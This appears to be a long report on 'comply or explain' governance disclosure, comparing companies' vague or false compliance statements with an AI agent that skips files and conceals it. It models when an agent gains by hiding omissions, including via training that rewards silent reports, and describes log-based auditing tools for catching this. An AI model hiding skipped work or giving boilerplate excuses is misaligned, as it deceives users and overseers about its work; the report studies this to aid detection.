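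## The case that explanations help only when someone checks them

On the third view, a duty to explain helps about as much as readers check the explanations. Authors write informative explanations when readers can test them and penalise the bad ones; otherwise boilerplate is easiest to write. This would account for some of the evidence on both sides. The judges who took in more of the case file expected to face colleagues and professors, while the people at the photocopier had little reason to question a stranger with five pages to copy.

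### Whether shareholders can do the checking

Comply or explain leaves the checking to shareholders. Keay (2014), in *Comply or explain in corporate governance codes*, asked whether the UK should keep relying on shareholders or give a public body the power to determine whether companies comply and whether they adequately explain their departures.

Shareholders are poor judges of companies' explanations, partly because few of them gain enough from checking. Suppose studying one company's explanations properly costs £2,000, and better governance would be worth £100,000 to all its shareholders together. An investor with 1% of the shares would pay the whole £2,000 and gain £1,000. Keay notes that such an investor may not think monitoring worthwhile, and has little influence without allies. A large investor has influence but may be unable to sell in protest, because its investment policy or contracts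 forbid it or because selling so many shares would mean a heavy loss. Shareholders can sometimes sue on the company's behalf, but they need a court's permission, which is hard to get.

The European Commission (2011) observed in a consultation paper that investors "often take little action" over governance statements. It added that comply or explain may work much less well where one shareholder controls the company. Even if the other shareholders read an explanation closely, they can still be outvoted.

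Accounting professor Philip Shrives and management professor Niamh Brennan recommended in Board Agenda that the FRC set up a body to monitor explanations, similar to the panel that reviewed companies' financial statements. The European Commission proposed a narrower role, in which public authorities would check whether an explanation was informative and complete but would not judge the business decision behind it. They could publish their findings and perhaps impose formal sanctions in the most serious cases. An authority could object if a board said only that combining the roles of chair and chief executive was right for the company, but it could not order the board to separate them. This seems workable, because an official can recognise boilerplate without knowing how to run the company.

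### Objections to a public judge

One objection is cost. The FRC argued in 2012 that the cost of more formal regulation would be hard to justify because the 350 largest listed companies already followed 96% of the provisions that applied to them. But a public judge of explanations would aim to improve the explanations for the remaining departures, and the 96% figure doesn't measure their quality.

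Cheffins and Reddy (2022) argue in *Thirty Years and Done* that the code as a whole now probably costs companies much more than it delivers. It grew from 19 provisions in 1992 to 41 provisions and 18 principles in 2018. They would abolish it and move a few of its topics into the listing rules as plain disclosure requirements. On their view, another layer of review would make matters worse.

Opponents also feared rigidity. *UK regulator endorses comply or explain* (2011) reports that the FRC expected companies would be tempted to ask the regulator in advance whether an explanation was acceptable, which would leave shareholders out of the discussion. This could also produce more boilerplate, because wording that the regulator has approved is even safer to copy than wording that a competitor's shareholders let pass.

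The last objection is that the code would lose its flexibility. The UK Government joined the FRC in telling the European Commission to leave the judging to shareholders. *German Corporate Governance Code Commission Questions EU Proposal for Public Monitoring* (2011) reports that the commission responsible for Germany's code had "fundamental reservations" about public review under a voluntary code. But shareholders can also make a code rigid. Cheffins and Reddy argue that investors who tick boxes already push companies into arrangements that may not suit them.

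The FRC offered a compromise in which shareholders who had failed to get a better explanation from a company could refer the matter to the regulator, which could then insist on one. This would cost less than reviewing every statement and would leave shareholders in charge. But the regulator would step in only after a shareholder had read the explanation and cared enough to complain, and Keay and others doubt that shareholders will do this.

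### When disclosure pays

Two separate things matter in this dispute: how likely readers are to catch a problem, and how they treat an author who admits one. The model below was made for this report as an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose an author has left something out and is deciding whether to say so. Admitting it costs *A*, perhaps in the form of an awkward meeting with investors. Hiding it costs nothing unless a reader finds it. The chance of that is *q*, and the cost to the author is then *H*. Hiding therefore costs *q* × *H* on average, and disclosure pays when

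*A* < *q* × *H*

Suppose the penalty for admitting an omission is *A* = 2 and the penalty for being caught hiding one is *H* = 10. The agent then does better by disclosing only if *q*, the chance that the reader finds a hidden omission, exceeds 0.2. If readers punish every admission, so that *A* = 6, then *q* must exceed 0.6. An agent whose reader would find a third of hidden omissions therefore discloses in the first case but not in the second.

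Readers who reject every departure, whatever the reason, raise *A*, and so do outsiders. At the FRC's 2011 meetings, companies worried that fuller disclosure would bring lawsuits or hostile press coverage, and both companies and investors were concerned about the influence of proxy advisers, which advise investors how to vote. Shrives and Brennan warn that if comply or explain became "comply-or-else", some companies might misreport their compliance. The model also predicts misreporting when *A* rises and *q* does not.

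A second condition determines whether the author explains the omission properly. A specific explanation takes effort *e*. A vague one takes almost none, but there is a chance *r* that the reader notices the vagueness and imposes a penalty *P*. The specific explanation is worth writing when

*e* < *r* × *P*

With *e* = 1 and *P* = 5, *r* must exceed 0.2. Readers can meet one condition and fail the other. A user who compares the file list with the log but accepts any reason will learn that the agent skipped nine files, but the stated reason will be boilerplate such as "not relevant to this review". In 2006, German companies often disclosed a departure without giving a reason, when the law did not require one and *P* was low.

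The two conditions also interact, because admitting an omission takes more effort if readers insist on a specific explanation. With *A* = 2, *e* = 1 and *H* = 10, the author discloses only if *q* exceeds 0.3, up from 0.2. Demanding better explanations without looking harder for hidden omissions could therefore lead some authors to hide omissions they would otherwise have admitted. A good explanation may partly make up for the extra effort, though. The FRC expected that even box-ticking shareholders would be less likely to reject a strong one.

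### What the model leaves out

Many people admit omissions that nobody would have found, out of honesty or habit. The model wrongly predicts that they will stay silent. It also does not account for forgotten steps. An author who does not know about a gap cannot weigh the consequences of admitting it, and a heavier penalty will not make the author remember it. Comparing the work with a list of what the user asked for may reveal the gap.

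Nor do authors usually calculate. A company secretary who reprints last year's paragraph has probably not estimated *q*, and could not do so accurately.

The model also assumes that the omission has already happened, when the author might still do the work. Suppose the effort of doing it is as bad for the author as a penalty of 4, and *q* is 0.5, so the expected penalty for hiding the gap is 5. If *A* is 2, the author leaves the work undone and admits it. If *A* rises to 6, doing the work becomes the author's best choice. Harsh treatment of admissions can therefore make work more complete, but only where hiding is risky. If *q* is 0.1, the expected penalty for hiding is 1, and the author hides the gap whether *A* is 2 or 6. If the author cannot do the work because the missing file is encrypted, and *q* is 0.5, raising *A* from 2 to 6 leads the author to hide the gap instead of admitting it.

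### What the costs mean for an agent

The model can apply even if the agent calculates nothing. In one common kind of training, the developer scores many attempts at a task and adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If silent reports score better on average than candid ones, this training makes silence more likely.

| Quantity | Listed company | Agent |
|---|---|---|
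| *A*, cost of admitting | Votes against directors, bad press | Lower user rating or training reward for a report that admits to 31 of 40 files |
| *q*, chance of discovery | Auditors and attentive investors | Share of hidden gaps that a comparison with the log brings to light |
| *H*, cost of discovery | Public censure, lost trust | Training penalty for a silent or false report |
| *e*, effort of a specific reason | Directors' and lawyers' time | Extra steps to record or establish why a file went unread |
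| *r*, chance that a reader notices vagueness | Investors who read closely | Share of vague reasons that a grader recognises |
| *P*, penalty for vagueness | Questions at the annual meeting | Reward lost for a reason that would fit any file |

*A* may be substantial for agents, given Cat Wu's remark that people really dislike hearing that two out of five parts are done. A grader that sees only the closing report cannot find a gap the report conceals, so *q* is close to zero and the agent does better by staying silent, however large *H* is. If a log check finds one hidden gap in ten, *H* must be more than ten times *A* for disclosure to be the better choice. If it finds every gap, *H* need only exceed *A*.

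Developers are better placed than shareholders to check. A program can easily compare a list of files with a log, as Smyth and colleagues did, so a developer can raise *q* instead of relying on rare and severe penalties. Checking reasons is harder, because the log often does not show them. An ordinary user has little power to impose *H* on the model, so the point of checking is to find the nine files, whether or not the agent ever behaves differently.

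### Tying each claim to the log

A reviewer can check a report against a log only if the report's claim is precise enough. Drawing on auditing practice, Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, requires a claim to specify four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy the agent was to follow, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict is then "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

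These verdicts need different amounts of evidence. In Zhao's invented example, a firm states that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. One email without a valid approval contradicts the claim. Supporting it takes proof that the records include every such email and that each one had approval. That proof has to come from a record the agent does not write, such as the mail server's. A digital signature on the agent's own log can help show that nobody altered the entries, but it cannot reveal an email the agent never logged.

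A user could put the claim "I reviewed all 40 files" in this form by specifying the version of the folder, counting a file as opened if some of its text appears in a tool result, and using the log kept by the surrounding software to settle the claim. If that log is complete and contains nothing from nine of the files, it contradicts the claim. If the agent passed those nine files to a second agent whose log is lost, the claim can't be settled, but the user knows which record to look for.

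A long report may contain dozens of claims, each resting on a few entries among thousands. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a tool that links claims to evidence:

1. It runs alongside the agent, copies the session transcript and splits it by fixed rules into messages, tool calls and results.
2. A tracing agent groups these records into pieces of work, such as a command with its output, and then into phases such as inspection and validation.
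3. The tracing agent adds labelled links. A command "uses" a file or "produces" a table, a test checks a change, and a finding "supports" a claim.
4. A reviewer starts from a claim in the report, follows the links back and opens the original records.

Kim and colleagues tried it on two sessions of the coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5. In one, the agent analysed air-quality data. Its first script failed because a software package was missing, and the graph linked that failure to the repairs, the successful rerun and the final tables. In the other, the agent added a route-finding function to a Python library, and its closing message reported one passing test run. The graph showed that an early run tested the main behaviour and that the agent later added a check for missing nodes and a test for that check. A reviewer could therefore see how much the tests covered, as well as that they passed.

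These are demonstrations, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether reviewers find more errors with the graph. An earlier interface built for that purpose raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. The tracing agent is also a model, and its groupings and links can be incomplete or wrong, so the tool keeps the original records visible. *VeriGraph* (2026) takes a stricter approach for data analysis, in which the agent ties its claims to evidence as it works and can ground a claim only in an output that already exists.

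Neither method suits omissions well, because both trace claims, and a report that doesn't mention nine files makes no claims about them. The reviewer has to start from the task instead. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) has a model break a goal into small claims and mark those without evidence as "unverified", which does not mean false. For the billing program, the goal would become 40 claims, nine of them unverified. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) includes a category for missing required actions and checks findings mechanically where possible.

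A reader with a good log may not need the agent's account to establish what happened. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) tested whether adding that account helped two AI models, Luna and Sonnet, find evidence in agents' logs. Luna scored 60 out of 64 from the tool records alone and 55 with the account added. In a second format, its scores were 64 and 63. Sonnet scored 63 or 64 throughout, so it had almost no room to improve. The drop in Luna's score is too small to show that such accounts do harm, but neither model gained anything from them. An agent's explanation is more likely to be useful when it adds something the log lacks, such as the agent's reason for skipping a file, written down when it skipped it.

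## How informative companies' explanations have been

Researchers have collected companies' compliance statements and sorted the explanations by how informative they are. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005) followed 245 non-financial companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies listed in London, from December 1998 to June 2004. It covered eight provisions of the governance code then in force, including those on executives' notice periods and board committee membership. Across 1,286 annual reports, companies followed a provision in 8,712 cases and departed from it in 1,576 cases.

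### Two specific explanations in ten

The researchers counted an explanation as specific if it contained facts about the company's circumstances that a reader could verify, and as general otherwise. They counted departures with no explanation separately. They did not assess whether the reasons made business sense. In 2002, for example, GlaxoSmithKline explained that it gave executives two years' notice instead of one partly to protect its intellectual property. The researchers counted this explanation as specific.

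Companies did not explain 17% of their departures from the code, although it required them to. For a typical provision, about two departures in ten had no explanation, six had a vague one and two had a specific one.

Reuters and BBA both explained why they had not named a senior independent director, a non-executive to whom people can take concerns about the chair, but BBA's explanation was more informative. Reuters wrote in 1999 that "it considers such an appointment to be unnecessary at present", which any company could write about any post. BBA reported in 1998 that three new non-executive directors had joined in the past twelve months, and that "the Board should be given time to settle into its new composition". A shareholder could check the three appointments and ask a year later why the board still hadn't chosen anyone.

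Companies gave the best explanations in the study when they departed from the provision on senior independent directors. More than 40% of these departures were explained specifically, compared with 14% for nomination committees. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues noticed that companies gave varied reasons for not having a senior independent director, such as a fear of dividing the board. Many companies that departed from the provision on pay committees simply asserted that following it would not be in their interest.

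The researchers also used these counts to judge where allowing exceptions was worthwhile. For three provisions, departures with no explanation outnumbered those with a specific one. Two of the three set minimum numbers of non-executive and independent directors, and at least 95% of companies already followed them. Making those two compulsory would have done little harm, because few companies had a good reason to be exempt.

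### Better averages without better explanations

From 2001 the share of specific explanations rose and the share of vague ones fell. The collapses of Enron and WorldCom may have put more pressure on boards to explain themselves. But Faure-Grimaud and colleagues followed individual companies through the six years and found that most kept the same kind of explanation until they switched to compliance. The average improved because companies with poor explanations started complying sooner, so their explanations were no longer counted.

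Suppose ten companies depart from a provision and two of them explain why in specific terms. If four of the companies with vague explanations then start to comply, the share of specific explanations rises from 20% to 33%, even though no company has improved its explanation. Similarly, if a developer trains an agent to open more files, the average quality of its remaining explanations may change even if it explains each kind of omission as before.

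Companies that had stopped complying were especially uninformative. Most gave no explanation, and only one gave a specific, verifiable reason for a departure that was not temporary.

*A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance* (Shrives and Brennan, 2015) compares statements from 2004/5, the first year of a revised code, with statements from 2011/12, covering about 270 FTSE 350 companies in each period. The share of companies with at least one departure from the code fell from 75% to 47%, and the number of explanations fell from 438 to 208.

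They scored seven characteristics: location, comprehensiveness, originality, length, complexity, specificity and attestation (whether an auditor raised any concern). The table leaves out originality, which they tested separately.

| Characteristic | Measure | 2004/5 | 2011/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Companies with explanations at the start of the governance report | 54% | 63% |
| Comprehensiveness | Companies that gave each provision's number beside the description of the departure | 36% | 58% |
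| Length | Average words per explanation | 74 | 87 |
| Complexity | Average readability score (60 or more is standard English) | 22.7 | 23.3 |
| Specificity | Explanations with details particular to the company | 45% | 40% |
| Attestation | Auditors who raised a concern | None | None |

Explanations became longer and easier to find, but not more specific. The share that was vague, inadequate or missing rose from 55% to 60%. That change is about as large as its standard error, so it could be chance, but the trend differed by company size. Among the 100 largest companies, the share of specific explanations rose from 39% to 51%, which was not statistically significant. Among the next 250, it fell significantly, from 47% to 35%. Shrives and Brennan suggest that the biggest companies took more care because more people were watching them.

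Length is one of the weaker guides to quality among the seven measures. Shrives and Brennan rate 100 to 199 words as the best length, reasoning that longer explanations usually take more effort. BBA's 57-word explanation falls in the fourth of their six length bands, but it is more informative to a shareholder than many longer ones would be.

Shrives and Brennan proposed that companies list departures in a table, with columns for the provision, the reason, how the company still ensures good governance, and whether it intends to comply later. A table would make a missing explanation obvious. They also expected it to solve the problem of vagueness, which seems optimistic, because Reuters could have put its sentence about an unnecessary appointment in the reason column without adding any detail.

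### Whose words companies reuse

If companies imitate one another, as sceptics expect, their explanations should share wording. Shrives and Brennan checked this with Turnitin, which universities use to detect plagiarism. They uploaded 32 companies' explanations for letting one person serve as both chair and chief executive.

Twelve explanations partly matched other companies' statements, but only because the companies had used the code's wording to describe the provision. They had not copied a competitor's reason for departing from it. More than a third matched student essays, apparently because students had written about these companies. One matched an FRC report.

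Over two thirds completely matched the company's own accounts for the same year or a later one. A match with the same year's accounts only means that the software found the original document, so this figure doesn't show how many companies reused their text. But Shrives and Brennan, like Faure-Grimaud and colleagues before them, did find that some companies kept the same explanation from year to year.

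The test gives little evidence that companies copy each other's sentences. However, it was small, and it compared wording, so it would have missed a board that borrowed a competitor's reason and rephrased it. Companies can also write boilerplate without copying. In 1998 Rentokil Initial said that its directors' long contracts were "in the best interests of the company", a phrase it could have written without seeing another company's explanation.

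Copying was much clearer among the auditors. They had to review whether each company's statement reflected its compliance with nine provisions, and all of them used almost identical wording, based on a template from the UK's Auditing Practices Board. A shareholder could not tell from this standard paragraph how carefully the auditor had checked. Auditors were not required to assess the explanations, so their lack of complaints does not show that the explanations were good. In 2004/5, auditors made errors at six companies, mostly by referring to the seven provisions they had reviewed under the previous code. In 2011/12, they cited the 2008 code in five cases when the 2010 version applied. They seem to have reused old text without checking it.

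### Germany after the silence ended

Seidl and colleagues found that in 2006, when German law did not yet require reasons, companies there gave none for 39% of their departures from the corporate governance code. *Firm Performance and Comply or Explain Disclosure in Corporate Governance* (Rose, 2016) reports that comply or explain later became a mandatory disclosure rule in every EU member state.

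Ali (2024), in *Real Effects of the German Corporate Governance Code*, sorted 2,857 explanations that German companies published between 2015 and 2018. By then only one company had left a departure unexplained. The explanations divided as follows:

| What the company wrote | Share |
|---|---|
| A generic reason, such as "we believe" or "in our opinion" | 40% |
| A reason specific to the company, such as its size or structure | 30% |
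| A description of what it did instead | 14% |
| A statement that it partly complied | 12% |
| A promise to comply later | 4% |

Generic reasons now made up about the same share as silence had in 2006. This is the best evidence so far for the sceptics' prediction that companies forced to explain themselves would replace silence with stock phrases. But Seidl and colleagues had found that only 22% of German explanations gave a reason based on the company's situation, whereas Ali classed 30% as specific. The requirement may have produced more real reasons as well as more stock phrases.

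The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different sets of companies and Ali's generic category is broader than Seidl and colleagues' "empty justification". Ali's category probably includes some companies that did offer an argument, by objecting to a provision on principle.

The proportions barely changed over the four years Ali studied. Generic reasons stayed between 39% and 41%, because companies tended to reuse similar explanations and rarely tried to comply after an initial departure.

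The quality of explanations also differed between parts of the German code. In the section on cooperation between the two boards that large German companies have, 83% of explanations were generic and 3% were specific. In the section on the management board, which covers executive pay, 35% were specific. A company's overall score can therefore depend heavily on which provisions it departs from.

### What investors did with the explanations

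The supermarket chain Morrison had no non-executive directors, no audit committee and no formal pay committee when it published its 2004 statement. It departed from six of the eight provisions that Faure-Grimaud and colleagues studied. Its only comment on the lack of non-executive directors was that the board was mindful of the code and would "regularly review the situation".

Shareholders apparently did not object while the company was doing well. In 2004 Morrison took over Safeway, a rival chain, and that July it issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history. Three more followed in quick succession, and shareholders began pressing for change. Morrison appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September. By July 2005 its shares had underperformed the FTSE 100, the index of the largest listed companies, by nearly 40%.

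This is one company, and the trouble began with a takeover, so the case does not show that non-executive directors would have prevented it. It does show that shareholders acted after the results had deteriorated, and that they wanted compliance, not a better explanation. MacNeil and Li found something similar in a study of 18 large British companies that repeatedly departed from the code. According to Shrives and Brennan's summary of the study, investors judged departures by the share price.

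A board gains little by writing a specific explanation if investors ignore explanations in good years and demand compliance in bad ones. This would explain why companies in the British study went straight from vague explanations to compliance. In a 2005 letter to the Financial Times, the chair of the publisher Informa complained that some shareholder organisations "at best ignored" explanations and at worst criticised companies for not ticking every box.

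Some evidence suggests that companies give better explanations to more attentive readers. Reggy Hooghiemstra studied 331 annual statements by Dutch companies from 2005 to 2009, giving one point for no explanation, two for a generic one and four for a specific one. According to Shrives and Brennan's summary, companies gave less informative explanations if they had weaker boards, more debt, fewer analysts following them or more scattered shareholders.

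These results fit the view that explanations improve when somebody checks them, since analysts read company statements as part of their job and an investor with a large stake has a reason to read them. The results also weaken the European Commission's concern that comply or explain may work less well under a controlling shareholder, at least for the quality of explanations. But the presence of institutional investors made no clear difference, and companies with many analysts may differ from others in ways the study did not measure.

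### Whether companies that explain well also perform well

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues compared the returns on two hypothetical share portfolios. One held companies that complied fully or gave specific explanations for their departures, and the other held companies that gave vague explanations or none. The first returned about 5% more a year. The gap exceeded 12% a year when the researchers compared only companies with similar sizes and similar ratios of accounting value to market value.

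Returns did not differ significantly between companies that complied and companies that did not. Companies that did not comply but gave specific explanations did about as well as those that complied. The researchers concluded that a poor explanation can be a sign of poor governance, and that investors had not yet noticed this.

A gap of 12% a year is too large to take at face value. The calculation does not adjust for momentum (the tendency of rising shares to keep rising), which the researchers acknowledge probably differed between the groups. They also chose only companies in the index at the end of 2003, so any that had failed or shrunk out of it by then are missing.

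Even a reliable gap would not show that writing better explanations improves a company, because well-run companies may both write better explanations and earn higher returns. None of these studies had the comparison group needed to test the effect of the explanations, such as similar companies that could depart from the code without explaining.

The most favourable evidence since then comes from Canada. Luo and Salterio (2014), in *Governance Quality in a "Comply or Explain" Governance Disclosure Regime*, scored companies on 47 recommended practices. A company got nothing for ignoring a practice, one point for adopting it, and two for explaining how it met the same aim in another way. Companies with higher scores tended to have a higher market value relative to assets and, more weakly, a higher return on shareholders' equity. When they instead treated adoption as better than explanation,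 these links weakened or disappeared.

Fewer than 7% of the Canadian companies adopted all 47 practices, but about 45% adopted between 42 and 46. Luo and Salterio argue that companies would hardly stop so close to full adoption unless the last few practices were costly for them. Companies adopted an independent chair least often and explained its absence most often, and Canada has a limited supply of qualified directors. This suggests that many companies used the flexibility for its intended purpose. However, the data came only from 2006, and Ali objects that the score treated all explanations alike, whatever they contained. If so, the score can show that companies can succeed while departing from a practice and explaining why, but not that a specific explanation is better than a vague one.

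Later studies that did score quality had conflicting results. *Governance disclosure quality and market valuation of firms in UK and Germany* (Ullah, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) combined compliance and the quality of explanations in one index. Ali reports that it found a positive link between the index and company performance in the UK but none in Germany. In Ali's own German data, large companies performed worse when they gave more explanations, whether specific or generic. One possible reason is that a candid explanation also reveals a problem to the market.

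Rose found that Danish companies with higher scores earned better returns on equity and assets. These links disappeared when Rose allowed for a one-year delay or used a measure of market value.

These results are hard to combine because the studies score companies differently. A company that follows every provision gets full marks from Ali and Rose, but only half marks from Luo and Salterio. The studies do not establish that better explanations lead to better performance, but the Canadian and British results count against the assumption that a company that departs from a code must be badly run.

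### How much depends on who does the scoring

The FRC reported in 2012 that, by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton's count, two thirds of the companies that departed from the code explained why in meaningful detail. The academics Shrives and Brennan classed only 40% of explanations from about the same time as specific. The figures differ partly because one is a share of companies and the other a share of explanations, but "meaningful detail" is probably also an easier test to pass.

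The FRC had described one company's reason for combining the roles of chair and chief executive as "succinct", but Shrives and Brennan considered the same explanation limited and general.

Rose's examples show that an explanation can be good without being specific. The Danish code recommended a retirement age for directors. S.P. Group declined to set one because it considered an age limit discriminatory and thought that "capacity and contribution is more important than age". Rose accepted this as a good explanation. It is a real argument, but any company could make it, so it would fail the swap test and would probably count as general in the British studies.

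Rose rejected two other explanations for having no age limit. Brd. Klee wrote only that it had decided not to have one, which restates the departure without giving a reason. TopoTarget wrote that it "follows the practice of comparable companies", an unusually open admission that it was copying others.

Researchers can reduce this subjectivity, as Seidl and colleagues did by using two coders, but cannot remove it. Rose emailed every company the list of recommendations on which it had scored zero and invited it to object, but fewer than 5% replied. Differences between studies are therefore weaker evidence than differences within one study, where the same people applied the same rules throughout. The finding that British explanations grew longer without becoming more specific comes from a comparison within one study.

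### Claims of compliance that were false

Arcot and Bruno checked the explanations in the British study against other information and found that some were inaccurate. The swap test and most of the scores described above do not measure whether a reason is true.

Rose also checked companies' claims to have complied, comparing each statement with the company's annual report and website. The study covered 155 Danish companies and 71 recommendations for the 2010 financial year, 11,005 items in total.

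| What the company did | Items | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|
| Complied, as it claimed | 9,012 | 81.9% |
| Claimed to comply but did not | 499 | 4.5% |
| Departed and explained it well | 998 | 9.1% |
| Departed and explained it poorly or not at all | 496 | 4.5% |

Companies departed from a recommendation in 1,993 cases. They explained half of these departures well and a quarter poorly, and in the other quarter they falsely said that they had complied. These false claims were a small share of all items.

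The actual number of false claims may be higher, because Rose had to accept any claim that outsiders could not check. Many of the false claims Rose caught were about things a company had promised to publish. For example, 32% of companies said they disclosed how many board meetings they held during the year, but did not give the number. Another 33% said they disclosed how the board had evaluated its own performance, but typically reported only that an evaluation had taken place.

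Some of these judgements were strict. Rose found that 39% of companies wrongly claimed to describe their directors' skills, because they had listed only the directors' education and other posts, but a company might have believed that this was enough. Denmark had only recently made comply or explain mandatory, so some companies may not have been used to it. Whether a company reported its number of board meetings is less open to interpretation, since the number is either in the annual report or not.

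These three recommendations and a fourth, that boards specify the skills they need, account for about two fifths of all the false claims. All four ask a company to publish something, so a false claim is easy to detect. Rose suggests that reported compliance may generally be higher where outsiders find it harder to verify. An agent's claim to have opened 40 files is as easy to check as the number of board meetings, but a claim to have reviewed the files carefully is closer to those that Rose had to take at face value.

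Studies that look only at the departures companies admit will miss false claims of full compliance. Shrives and Brennan left out every company that claimed full compliance, 53% of their sample by 2011/12. The share of companies reporting a departure fell from 75% to 47%, and part of that fall could have come from boards that stopped admitting departures without ending them. Shrives and Brennan warned about this kind of misreporting.

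## What regulators did about poor explanations

British companies also made false claims of full compliance. The regulator, the FRC, read the annual reports of about 100 listed companies for its *Corporate Governance Review 2020* (2020). Most were reporting for the first time under the 2018 version of the Code, and 58 of the companies claimed to have followed every provision.

Forty-three of the 58 companies appeared to have departed from Provision 38, which says that executives' pension contributions should be in line with those of the workforce. Some had neither aligned the contributions nor set a date for doing so, and others had not published them in full. Some of those that had not published them in full may have complied but reported it badly, so the number of false claims about pensions could be slightly lower than 43.

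Claims about chairs were easier to check, because Provision 19 limits a chair to nine years on the board. The FRC cited a count by Grant Thornton in which 48 companies had a chair who had passed the limit, but only 31 of them reported departing from the provision. One company that did not acknowledge this had a chair who had been on the board for over 20 years, according to the FRC's 2021 guidance.

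Other companies wrote that they had complied with the whole Code "except as specifically identified in this report", so shareholders had to search a long document for the exceptions. An agent could also make its omissions hard to find by writing "I reviewed all 40 files except where noted".

### Five criteria for a good explanation

In February 2021 the FRC published guidance with five criteria for explaining a departure, and it kept them in the March 2026 edition. The table shows the criteria beside the insurer Admiral's explanation for keeping Annette Court as chair beyond the nine-year limit. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2022) reprinted that explanation as a good example.

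| Criterion | What the company should provide | What Admiral wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The provision and the circumstances | Court became chair in 2017 after five years as a director, and reached nine years in March 2021 |
| Convincing rationale | The alternative it chose, and why | The founder had stepped down as chief executive in December 2020, and the board wanted continuity under his successor |
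| Risks and mitigation | What could go wrong, and what the board is doing about it | The chair might challenge decisions less, so the senior independent director would monitor her objectivity |
| Timescale | Whether and when it will comply | Court would leave by March 2024 at the latest |
| Clarity | Plain language and enough detail to persuade | It named Provision 19 and called the extension a departure |

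Admiral also wrote that a review had found Court to be performing effectively, which almost any company could say of its chair. The rest of the explanation is useful because a shareholder could check the change of chief executive and, in 2024, whether Court had left.

The FRC contrasted explanations like this with three excerpts about chairs who were not independent when appointed, a departure from Provision 9. One company wrote that it had "fully explained and justified" the matter when the chair was appointed, so a shareholder would have to find an older document to learn the reason. Another said it wanted to retain the chair's skills and experience and ensure continuity for customers. The third excerpt was the statement quoted earlier, that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively".

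None of these explains why the chair was not independent to begin with. The FRC wants companies to give that reason and explain why a new, independent chair might not offer the same or better skills. They should also consider how the chair's position affects the board and describe any plans for a successor. A company that wants to keep its chair for their experience would therefore have to compare them with possible replacements, who would presumably also have experience.

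Sixteen companies in the 2020 sample disclosed a departure from Provision 9, and the FRC found none of their explanations satisfactory. Across all provisions, it counted 74 departures and four high-quality explanations.

The three excerpts in the 2026 guidance are the ones the FRC printed in 2021, with minor wording changes. At least one comes from a report on the 2019 financial year. The excerpts show clearly what the regulator means by "vague", but they are not evidence of how companies were writing in 2026.

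### A softer approach in 2026

In 2021 the FRC let companies judge how much detail each criterion needed but expected them to address all five. It now calls the criteria a "helpful checklist" and lets companies decide how fully to address each one. The 2021 edition also told companies with an indefinite departure to write a new explanation every year and not rely on the previous year's. The 2026 edition does not repeat that instruction, although reused explanations are among the most common faults researchers have found.

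In its newer guidance, the FRC encourages shareholders and proxy advisers to take departures into account "positively" in their voting policies, especially where a company has explained them well. In terms of the model described earlier, the FRC is trying to reduce *A*, what a company loses by admitting a departure. That could make companies more candid, but it gives them little reason to write better explanations unless investors also reject the poor ones.

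The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) reports that eight companies had departed from the provision recommending that an outside party help review the board's performance at least every three years. The FRC paraphrased one thin explanation, in which the company had used an anonymous questionnaire and considered that sufficient. It said a stronger explanation would typically give the date of the last external review, the reason for not holding one this year, the alternative used, any plans for a future external review and some of the findings.

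It then offered a "more robust example". The company had been due an external review in 2021 but had put it off each year because so many directors had changed, and had carried out internal reviews with a third-party survey instead. This explanation gives a checkable reason and describes the alternative. But it does not give the date of the last external review, and it says only that the board will decide on the best method for 2025, so a shareholder might reasonably suspect that the board would find a reason to postpone again. The explanation is specific, but it may still be a poor reason for going so long without an external review.

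### How many companies disclosed a departure

The FRC has repeated its review every year. The table shows how many companies in each sample of about 100 disclosed at least one departure, and the FRC's opinion of the explanations.

| Review | Companies disclosing a departure | The FRC's opinion of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 42 | Four of 74 were high quality |
| 2021 | 64 | No significant improvement |
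| 2022 | 73 | Only four were good |
| 2023 | 63 | Slight improvement, but too much boilerplate |
| 2024 | 28 | Often vague |
| 2025 | 25 | Increasingly clear, though some were still narrow |
| 2026 | 39 | Inconsistent |

The samples are similar enough for a rough comparison. Each includes FTSE 100, FTSE 250 and smaller listed companies, but the FRC draws a new sample every year, so it does not track the same boards over time. The 2024 review used 130 companies to examine risk but only 100 to count departures. One passage in the 2022 review gives that year's total as 63, but 73 is almost certainly right, because the other 27 companies in the sample claimed full compliance.

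With random samples of 100, the fall from 63 to 28 is more than five times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. The difference between 28 and 25 is small enough to be chance. The rise to 39 in the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real but could be partly chance. The 39 is also the first figure under the 2024 Code, and the review included a new assessment of smaller companies, which departed slightly more often. The March guidance may have encouraged companies to admit more departures, but it came too late for many reports on 2025.

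### Why the number rose and then fell

The pension provision explains much of the rise. According to the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2021), only 16% of the companies with unaligned pensions had declared a departure in the 2020 sample, compared with 43% a year later. Combining these percentages with the number of companies that declared one gives an estimate of how many did not:

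| Review | Declared a pension departure | Did not declare it | Share declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 11 | About 58 | 16% |
| 2021 | 27 | About 36 | 43% |
| 2023 | 36 | 11 | 77% |

The number of companies declaring a departure more than tripled, while the number that actually had one fell from about 69 to 47. More companies were following the provision, and those that weren't had become more candid, but counting only declared departures would have made compliance appear to fall. Similarly, if a developer's dashboard shows more disclosed omissions after an update, the agent may be skipping more files or reporting more of the files it always skipped.

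The sharp fall in 2024 may have happened because companies started to comply, yielded to pressure from investors, or stopped admitting departures.

There is good evidence that companies started to comply. In the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2023), 31 of the 36 companies that declared a pension departure said they had fixed it by the end of 2022 or would in 2023. Many of the other five were honouring contracts signed before the 2018 Code took effect. By 2025 only three companies in the sample explained a departure from the pension provision.

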